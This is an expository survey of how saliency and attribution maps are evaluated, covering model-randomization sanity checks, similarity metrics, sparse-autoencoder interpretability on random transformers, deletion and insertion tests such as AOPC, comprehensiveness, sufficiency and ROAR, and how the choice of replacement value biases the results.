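When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may too, since there is nothing else to respond to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the two networks' saliency maps could then match even if the method described both networks correctly.

They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In a third, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different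 maps for trained and random networks on all three tasks. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map marked both.

The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but the maps differ enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether. This result doesn't help the user of the bone X-ray, because that map would still look the same if the network had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a debugging method must depend on the model. Their revised test averages the change in the map over tasks, so a method will usually pass if its map changes on one task. They conclude that this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

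Test results depend on the network as well as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four saliency methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the maps for 15 detections on a checklist with a maximum of 7 points. With every method, the maps scored 7 for EfficientDet-D0 and 5 for SSD. For Faster R-CNN, they scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with Guided Backpropagation. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation removes no negative gradients and gives the same result as the plain gradient. A published result therefore may not hold for a network with a different design.

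### What survives when the top layers are random

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that randomization and occlusion tests can rank saliency methods differently. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient methods when they randomized the model's weights, but clearly better when they covered the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches and measured the drop in confidence. They give several reasons why a faithful map might change little as the top layers become random.

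Randomizing a model from the top layer down leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can respond to it either, so the grass should score zero before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 when they kept its lower layers and randomized the rest. A lake surface and a lawn stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the hole on a golf green stayed marked.

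Skip connections preserve even more, because each block in a ResNet adds its result to a copy of its input, and randomizing the block's weights leaves that copy intact. After Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. Both the map and the model's output barely changed, so a large change in the map would have been misleading.

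Large activations also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are randomized. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the second group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, even though the layers above it are random.

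These arguments apply to partial randomization, and much less to a network with no trained weights left, so they don't explain the X-ray example, where all the weights were random. *GeoXplain* (2026), a system for explaining weather models, randomized a forecasting network from its output back to its input. The maps of every method it tested collapsed completely only once the earliest components were random too.

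### Why noise gets the best score

Low similarity between maps can also be misleading. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. For two unrelated maps, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A "saliency method" that drew random numbers and ignored both the image and the model would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good result to noise rather than to faithfulness.

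Binder and colleagues still accept the test's principle that changing the weights should change the map. They recommend using the test only to detect whether the map changes at all, not to rank methods whose maps do change. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, they add that anyone who tunes a saliency method to do well on the test may choose a noisier one.

### Revised versions of the test

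Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions of the randomization test. The Smooth version averages every method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing them, and randomizes the network from the bottom layer up. Averaging made gradient maps look more similar before and after randomization, as expected if noise had made them seem more sensitive to it than they were. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

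Their Efficient version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It computes

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the map for the trained network, ê is the map for a fully random one, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. The idea is that a random network should produce a less orderly map, so the entropy should rise. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Pure noise is equally disorderly both times and scores about zero.

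This removes the advantage of noise, but a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If the highlighted region moved from a dog to a cat but otherwise stayed the same, the test's score would be zero even though the map had changed in the way that matters most. In practice, the Efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the original result. In some settings it also ranked random scores slightly above Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

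Hedström and colleagues then measured how consistent each version of the test is when they add small or large disturbances. One of the two revisions had the highest reliability in all 16 settings, but the best score was only 0.74 out of 1 and many of the differences were small. They also report that all ten saliency methods changed to some degree when the weights were random. If any change counts as a pass, even Guided Backpropagation passes, so a tester needs to decide beforehand how much change is enough.

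Recent work still uses the original test, but with different measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and HOG similarity but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the choice of measure would have reversed the result for one method. Its maps from before and after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99, but an SSIM of 0.45 to 0.56.

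Cosine similarity, another common measure, can stay high even when the ranking changes completely. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank the features in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. The value is high whenever all the scores are positive and close together. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes a medical-image classifier with a built-in map, reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 with random weights, although the rank correlation was negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

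A tester can avoid most of these problems by including a fully random network, repeating the test with several sets of random weights, and reporting both signed and absolute correlations. The report should also include the model's outputs, since a map can't be expected to change much if the outputs stay the same. Two control maps, one made of random scores and the other of the input multiplied by random numbers, show how much similarity to expect from a map that contains nothing the model has learned.

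### Results for text models

Integrated gradients appear to do better on text than on images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then randomized it from the top layer down. The median cosine similarity between the old and new maps was close to zero, whether or not they multiplied the gradients by the input. For images, leaving out the multiplication cut the SSIM almost in half.

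They attribute the contrast to how word scores are computed. An embedding has no visible structure like the outline of a digit, and a word's score is a sum over all the numbers in its embedding. When the gradients are random, positive and negative terms largely cancel, so little of the input's pattern remains.

This explanation is plausible, but part of the apparent difference between text and images may come from measuring them differently. Cosine similarity keeps the signs of the scores, so it falls to zero when the signs become random. On images too, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomized, with or without multiplying by the input. The study also checked only ten inputs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues sensibly recommend looking at maps both with and without the input multiplier.

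### When a method needs to pass

Whether a method has to pass these tests depends on its use. A developer looking for a fault in a trained model needs a map that depends on the weights, while a researcher studying how scans relate to diagnoses needs one that also depends on the labels. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map that fails could still be informative about the network's architecture, which affects what even a random network responds to. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

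Passing is never enough to show that a map is correct. Reversing the sign of every score in a correct map makes evidence for the prediction appear as evidence against it. The reversed map is wrong about every feature, yet it responds to the weights exactly as much as the correct one does, and both rank correlations are the same. Sarpong and Commey similarly caution that a method can pass both the weight and the label test and still be uninformative for the task.

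### Random transformers and sparse autoencoders

The same kind of control has exposed a problem in research on language models. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activations into many features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a recognisable concept. Since there may be tens of thousands, they often have a language model explain each one and then score how well the explanation predicts when the latent is active.

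Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on what the model has learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, made five variants of each, and trained separate autoencoders on the layers of each variant, using 100 million tokens of text.

| Variant | Weights inside the model | Token embeddings |
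|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized except embeddings | Random, with the original mean and variance | Trained |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the original mean and variance | Random, with the original mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

For 100 latents from each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation based on passages that activated the latent. It then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

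On the largest model, the results for the trained and the three randomized variants overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The randomized variants did relatively worse on the smallest model, which fits earlier research in which scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also trained the autoencoders for some of the models on a billion tokens and got similar results.

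The high scores for random models may be accurate. A random model with fixed embeddings always represents the word "trainers" as the same list of numbers, and a latent can respond to that list. "Nouns denoting people who train others" is then a fairly good explanation of when the latent is active, even though the model has learned nothing about trainers. The control removes this regularity by giving the word a different list each time, and the control's score drops sharply.

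When Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent, they found a difference between the trained and random models that the average score did not show. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

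They conclude only that high average scores are not enough to show that autoencoders have found meaningful features in trained models, and they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find them. They recommend using random models as a routine control and measuring how abstract the features are. They leave open why random transformers give such interpretable latents. Language may already have the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to find, and a random network may preserve or even strengthen it.

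A related test leaves the language model trained and randomizes parts of the sparse autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either the directions of the features or their activation patterns to random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, they scored 0.69 compared with 0.72. On editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 compared with 0.72. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

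## Scoring a map by deleting what it highlights

A map that passes a randomization test may still rank the features wrongly. Deletion tests check the ranking by removing the highest-ranked words or pixels and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. Unlike input reduction, they use the original map throughout, so the result evaluates that map's ranking.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided photographs into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by saliency. They replaced the pixels in the highest-ranked square with random values, went on to the next square, and recorded the classifier's output for the original class after each step. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

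AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the total number of replacements. This is the average loss of confidence over all steps, including step 0, where nothing is missing. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, the losses are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the AOPC is 0.33. A higher score is better because it means that confidence fell early.

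Samek and colleagues tested three kinds of map on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, replacing 15.7% of each image. The best maps on all three came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Gradient maps did worse than a random order on one dataset, SUN397. They point out that the classifier had been trained on a different collection of scenes, MIT Places. On MIT Places images, gradient maps beat a random order, at least over the first steps.

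Gradient maps also measure sensitivity to small changes in the input, while the test measures the effect of deleting parts of it. In the earlier model of two investments, the gradient and gradient times input maps are both correct, but gradient times input does better on the test because setting the first investment to zero lowers the output far more than setting the second to zero. A map with a poor deletion score is a bad guide to the effects of deletion, but its scores aren't necessarily wrong.

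Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised two related curves. Their deletion test has four steps.

1. Record the model's confidence in the predicted class on the intact image.
2. Set the next few highest-ranked pixels to zero and record the confidence again.
3. Repeat step 2 until the whole image is black.
4. Plot confidence against the fraction of pixels deleted and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

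The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a larger area is better. (Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur because restoring an oval patch on a plain canvas might make the model see a balloon. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) demonstrates that the choice of replacement value can change which method wins.)

The deletion area and the AOPC measure nearly the same thing, since the AOPC is the starting confidence minus the average height of the deletion curve. Insertion instead tests whether the top features are enough by themselves, because when the top 10% of pixels are back in place, the other 90% are still missing.

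With ResNet50 on ImageNet, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE builds its maps by covering an image with thousands of random masks and measuring the model's confidence each time, which is much like the test. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, mention the objection that such tests may partly measure how similar a saliency method is to the test.

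### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. If r is the set of highlighted words and f is the model's confidence in its original prediction, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

Comprehensiveness is high when the model loses confidence without the highlighted words, and sufficiency is low when it stays confident with only those words. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident on the shortened text.

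A map gives every word a score, so the tester has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average number of words that people marked in the dataset. They also average the test results over several cutoffs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words) and call this average an AOPC too.

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels a ten-word sentence positive with a confidence of 0.90. Deleting the two words that the map ranks highest lowers the confidence to 0.40, while keeping only those two lowers it to 0.85. The map looks good on both comprehensiveness (0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50) and sufficiency (0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05).

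If deleting two words at random leaves an average confidence of 0.45, a random ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.45, and the map beats chance by only 0.05. Most of the drop then comes from the model's sensitivity to any missing words. Sufficiency needs a separate comparison. If two random words alone give a confidence of 0.30, random sufficiency is 0.60, and the map's 0.05 is far better than chance. A ten-word sentence has only 45 pairs of words, so a tester could try them all instead of sampling.

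### What random rankings reveal

DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings for each dataset. The table gives their results for a classifier built on BERT, averaged over the five sizes. FEVER asks whether a text supports a claim, and e-SNLI is SNLI with the evidence marked. Attention here means the weights the model uses to combine its representations of the words.

| Ranking | Film reviews, comp. | Film reviews, suff. | FEVER, comp. | FEVER, suff. | e-SNLI, comp. | e-SNLI, suff. |
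|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Sufficiency scores, where lower is better, can mislead when compared across datasets because the score of a random ranking varies. Attention scores 0.122 on FEVER, the same as a random ranking, while LIME scores 0.389 on e-SNLI, about 0.10 better than random. On e-SNLI, attention is worse than random for sufficiency and slightly better than random for comprehensiveness.

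A random ranking's score also depends on how the test removes features. In the breast-scan study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a random ranking had a deletion area of 0.355 when black patches covered the image, and the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When the researchers instead made the network ignore the deleted patches, the random ranking's area rose to 0.512 and every method clearly beat it.

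A random ranking may be too easy to beat if the important object is usually in the middle of the picture. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore added two other controls that ignore the model: a blob in the centre and an edge map. The paper tested explanations for detectors of AI-generated and AI-edited photographs in shop reviews. It accepts a map only if the confidence interval for the map's advantage over the best control is entirely above zero.

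The results depended heavily on the detector. One detector judged 96 of 100 edited photographs to be real, and no map of its decisions beat a random one. If a model hardly reacts to an edit, deleting the edited region can't change its output much, so even a correct map is unlikely to beat a random one. With a better detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random control on edited images and 8 did on fully generated ones. Kuturin and colleagues caution that comparing a map with the control doesn't prove that the map is uninformative or that it is faithful.

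### Choices that change the score

Testers can record whether the label changes or how far the probability falls. Model owners sometimes reveal only the label, but it is a crude measure, since a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete success while a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 does not count at all. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes another problem. Two reviews differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, and a map correctly highlights that word in both. Deleting it leaves two identical texts, which the model must label the same way. If that label is "positive", the map passes on the negative review and fails on the positive one. The paper proposes replacing the highlighted features with other values instead of erasing them.

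The number of deleted features matters because all rankings get the same score once every feature is deleted. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports comprehensiveness at nine deletion levels. With 10% of features removed, the proposed method scored 0.257 and a random ranking scored 0.030. With 90% removed, the scores were 0.870 and 0.838. Averaging over the whole curve dilutes the early differences, which matter most to someone who looks only at the brightest part of a heatmap.

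Tests that compare methods should also delete the same amount of text for each one. Some tests for language models keep each word with a probability equal to its saliency score, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more text. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this can inflate a method's result. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

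Deleting the most important features first tests the top of the ranking. The reverse order tests whether the features at the bottom are unimportant, and with a good map the model's confidence then stays high for as long as possible. The score also depends on whether the map has signs, which separate evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. A map of absolute values can put strong evidence against the prediction at the top. Deleting that evidence raises the confidence, so the map gets a bad score for highlighting a feature that did matter.

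Finally, the tester can delete features singly or in groups. Samek and colleagues deleted squares of pixels, and a text test could remove whole phrases. Some evidence lies only in a combination of features. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model that matches the name "Rodney" in a claim to the same name in the evidence. A list of important single words can't show that the model relies on the match, so some methods score pairs of words or longer spans.

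Because of these choices, two papers can report different quantities under the same name. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the original confidence. In the invented example, this would change the score from 0.50 to 0.56 with the same map and model.

### Redundant and interacting words

Each score can miss an important word. The first toy model below outputs 1 if the input contains "good", "great" or both, and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 if the input contains both "well" and "acted", and 0 otherwise. In each example, the input contains both words.

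| Model | Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" or "great" | "good" | 0 | 0 |
| "good" or "great" | "good", "great" | 1 | 0 |
| "well" and "acted" | "well" | 1 | 1 |
| "well" and "acted" | "well", "acted" | 1 | 0 |

Using sufficiency and comprehensiveness together is safer than using either score alone. If either "good" or "great" is enough for the model's prediction, a map that highlights only "good" gets a perfect sufficiency score. Comprehensiveness reveals that "great" is missing, but it doesn't reflect that the map was right to highlight "good". If the model needs both "well" and "acted", a map that highlights only "well" gets a perfect comprehensiveness score, and only sufficiency reveals that something is missing.

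Even used together, the two scores can mislead. The model in an earlier example labels both "not bad" and an empty review positive, but labels "not" and "bad" negative on their own. If the model is fully confident each time, a map that highlights both words has a comprehensiveness of 0, because deleting them together leaves the prediction unchanged. Its sufficiency is also 0, because the highlighted words are the whole review. Judging by these scores, the words seem unnecessary, yet deleting either one alone would reverse the prediction.

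All three models contain a non-additive interaction, as defined in *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026). A group of features interacts in this way if the model cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature of the group. The paper's method uses the Hessian to find interacting pixels, merges them into larger groups and scores each group as a unit. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessian can miss interactions where the model's output is flat. The model of "good" and "great" is flat when both words are present. A tester with a short text can check for interactions directly by deleting pairs of words as well as single words.

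### Comparing scores across models

A map of one model may score higher than a map of another only because the first model is easier to disrupt. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with four small models. Each has four features, all present, and its output falls from 1 to 0 when they are all gone. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of deletion can achieve. (They average over the four deletions and leave out step 0.)

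| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The correct map for the first model ranks the features x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃. Deleting them in that order gives cumulative losses of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The correct map for the second model scores higher, at 0.90, only because that model relies mostly on one feature. A score of 0.65 is higher than any map could get for the third model, and is the lowest possible score for the fourth.

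Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score to the range that the model allows on that input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The correct maps of both linear models now score 1. Finding the exact limits requires comparing every order of deletion, and 12 words have about 479 million orders. For longer texts, a beam search can estimate the limits. This took about a minute for a 100-word input to BERT and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. A beam size of five was enough on most datasets, but news articles needed 1,000.

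Edin and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on twelve language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalization hardly changed the ranking of methods within a model. On five datasets of longer texts, the rank correlation between the orders before and after normalization was 0.81 to 0.99, where 1 means no change. For rankings of models, it ranged from 0.25 to 1. They found eleven papers at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models, and these comparisons may need checking.

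A simpler adjustment is to scale confidence so that it is 1 for the intact input and 0 for the empty one. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this for a model that describes images, using the log-likelihood of the model's own answer. This scaling makes the curves easier to compare, but it can't replace the normalization of Edin and colleagues. Confidence in all four toy models already runs from 1 to 0, so the scaling wouldn't change their scores.

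Normalized scores still need to be compared with the score of a random ranking, which differs between models. Averaged over all deletion orders, the normalized score is one half for both linear models, one third for the "or" model and two thirds for the "and" model. A score of 0.6 would therefore be well above chance for the "or" model but below chance for the "and" model.

### Excellent scores for nonsense

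Input reduction produces fragments that score extremely well on sufficiency. If a map of DrQA's answer about Tesla and Astor's money highlighted only "did", its sufficiency would be 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the zero it would get if the model's confidence didn't change. The score is accurate, since "did" is enough for the model to give its answer, but it doesn't show that the model has a sensible reason for that answer.

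A sensible-looking map can score badly for the same reason. Deleting "Broncos" from the question about the Super Bowl slightly raised DrQA's confidence in the first word of its answer, so a map that highlighted only "Broncos" would have a comprehensiveness of −0.02. Edin and colleagues note the complaint that deletion leaves text that makes no sense to people, but reply that this should not matter for faithfulness. We agree, because faithfulness concerns the model. But this means a good score is not evidence that the model is sound.

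A saliency map can match the evidence people marked and still do no better than chance on a deletion test. In one ERASER dataset, the task is to determine what clinical trials found. Attention scores picked out the human-marked evidence far better than random scores did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.506 compared with 0.014. But their comprehensiveness was −0.002, practically the same as the −0.001 for random scores. The classifier was poor at this task, so it may not have been using the marked evidence at all.

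Improving a model can worsen its maps' sufficiency scores. After Feng and colleagues trained DrQA to be unsure about reduced inputs, it needed more of the question to keep its answer. Such a model should lose more confidence when a test keeps only a few highlighted words, so its maps would score worse on sufficiency. A developer who chose between the two versions by that score would probably pick the original, which still gives its answer when the question is reduced to "did".

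## Choosing what replaces the deleted features

A tester can cut a word out of a sentence, but has to replace a deleted pixel with something. Either change can produce an out-of-distribution input, so a fall in confidence may be due to the unusual input rather than the lost evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy a network can lose just because its inputs look unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore still held most of the information about the class, but the original network could not use it.

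Unfamiliar input can also keep a model's confidence too high, as when DrQA answered confidently after the question was cut to the single word "did". Deletion tests use confidence to measure how much evidence is left, which is unreliable when a model is confident on nonsense.

### Whether strangeness matters when the model is fixed

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* states and answers a serious objection to this worry. The objection is that when a trained model's confidence falls after a tester replaces some features, the replacement unambiguously caused the fall. Asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

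The paper's answer is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike the training data, the model's output also depends on things the data did not determine, such as the random initial weights and the designer's choice of settings. The paper calls scores based on these outputs socially misaligned, because they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

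Its example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. To score a word, the tester replaces it with a mask token and measures how much the model's confidence in its original label drops. The replacement input is always the same, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the model's sentiment training. Suppose the model labels "wonderful" positive and "dreadful" negative, each with a confidence of 0.95. If it gives the mask token a 0.50 probability of being positive, both words score 0.45. Another copy of the model, trained from a different random start, might give every real word the same probabilities as the first but give the mask token a 0.90 probability of being positive. Then "wonderful" scores 0.05 and "dreadful" scores 0.85.

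This case is extreme because the deletion removes the whole input. In a long review with one word masked, the other words should limit how far two copies can differ. The objection also still holds for anyone who wants to know how a model behaves when part of its input is missing. But most people read a heatmap as a description of how the model handles ordinary input, and for them the argument is convincing.

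### How much the replacement value changes the result

*Back to the Baseline* compared more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet50 network with 11 replacement values, including zeros, the average and median colours, a random colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. Rankings on the deletion test varied so much with the replacement value that a tester could pick one to favour a particular method. Rankings on the insertion test were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, where a method does well by quickly making the picture look normal again.

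The choice of replacement matters even for a linear model. For example, a model that computes 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 7 for the input (1, 4). The table gives the average output after a tester changes one feature.

| Change to the feature | Output after changing x₁ | Output after changing x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | 4 (down 3) | 3 (down 4) |
| Add uniform noise from 0 to 1 | 8.5 (up 1.5) | 7.5 (up 0.5) |
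| Replace it with uniform noise from 0 to 1 | 5.5 (down 1.5) | 3.5 (down 3.5) |

As with the two investments, gradient times input ranks the features correctly when the test sets them to zero. If the test adds noise instead, the output moves by the weight times the average noise, so x₁ matters more and the plain gradient ranks the features correctly. *Back to the Baseline* proves that for linear models, gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and RISE all get the best possible deletion score when the replacement value is zero. It also states that the gradient and SmoothGrad get the best score when the test adds noise.

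The second statement has a sign error. A lower output scores better on the deletion test, but noise between 0 and 1 raises the output when the weights are positive. Changing x₁ first gives outputs of 8.5 and then 9, while changing x₂ first gives 7.5 and then 9. The second order, which is the reverse of the gradient's order, therefore scores better. The statement becomes correct if the test subtracts the noise, or if all the weights are positive and the test measures the size of the change.

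The paper's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. For the input (4, 1), for example, the best order starts with x₁ when the replacement value is zero and with x₂ when the test adds noise. The ResNet50 experiments replaced pixels with noise, the third kind of change, so the statement about added noise does not directly explain their results.

A replacement value such as a grey or noisy patch can also act as evidence for the network, even though it looks empty to a person. When the researchers gave a network images made entirely of replacement values, it confidently predicted a class for most of them. Among the values they tested, those that removed more information also made the pictures stranger. They therefore propose searching for an image that brings every activation in the network's next-to-last layer close to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information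 and keeping the pictures from looking strange, but each network needs its own image, and a photograph with patches of that image in it will not necessarily have activations near zero.

Filling the gap with realistic content causes a different problem. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a correct map highlights the snow. If the tester deletes the snow and uses an image generator to fill the gap, the generator will probably add more snow. The prediction then stays the same, so the correct map fails the test.

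The breast-scan study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tried two replacement values besides black patches and attention masking, which makes the network ignore a patch. The network sorts scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

| What replaces a deleted patch | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
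| Black, outside the range of the scans | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White, outside the range of the scans | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| The scan's own lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

Grad-CAM's score hardly depended on the replacement value, but the random ranking's score did. Black patches seem to have ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. A network whose output didn't depend on the scan would average 0.333 over the three classes, not far below the random ranking's 0.355. With black patches, the confidence intervals for the random ranking and Grad-CAM overlap.

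In the third row, a dark value that occurs in the scan separated Grad-CAM from chance almost as well as attention masking did, so much of the problem came from using an impossible intensity. The study used only 116 test scans and a network with 57% accuracy, so its ranking of saliency methods may not hold elsewhere, but the effect of the black patches is large enough to take seriously.

### Which model each remedy tests

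Researchers have proposed several workarounds, but some replace the model as well as the deleted features, so a good score no longer describes the model that produced the saliency map.

| Remedy | Main step | Model that gives the score | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Delete features from all the data and retrain | New models | Several models for each amount deleted |
| Recursive ROAR | Make new maps after each retraining | New models | The same, one step after another |
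| ROAD | Fill gaps from neighbouring pixels | The original | None |
| Training on masked inputs | Train the model with words missing | The original, if its own training included this | About twice as many examples |
| EVAL-X | Train a model to judge masked inputs | A separate evaluator | One model |
| F-Fidelity | Fine-tune the model on masked inputs | A fine-tuned copy | One fine-tuning run |
| Attention masking | Make the model ignore deleted parts | The original | None |

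### Removing features and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is the method that Hooker and colleagues introduced. It makes the damaged inputs familiar by training on them.

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
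4. Repeat step 3 with different random starts, then repeat the whole procedure for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better saliency method, and the baseline is deleting pixels chosen at random. With five random starts, testing one method requires training 25 networks per dataset. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR only on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 because training so many networks takes a lot of computation.

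Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which deleted the 12 useless features first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began deleting the useful features.

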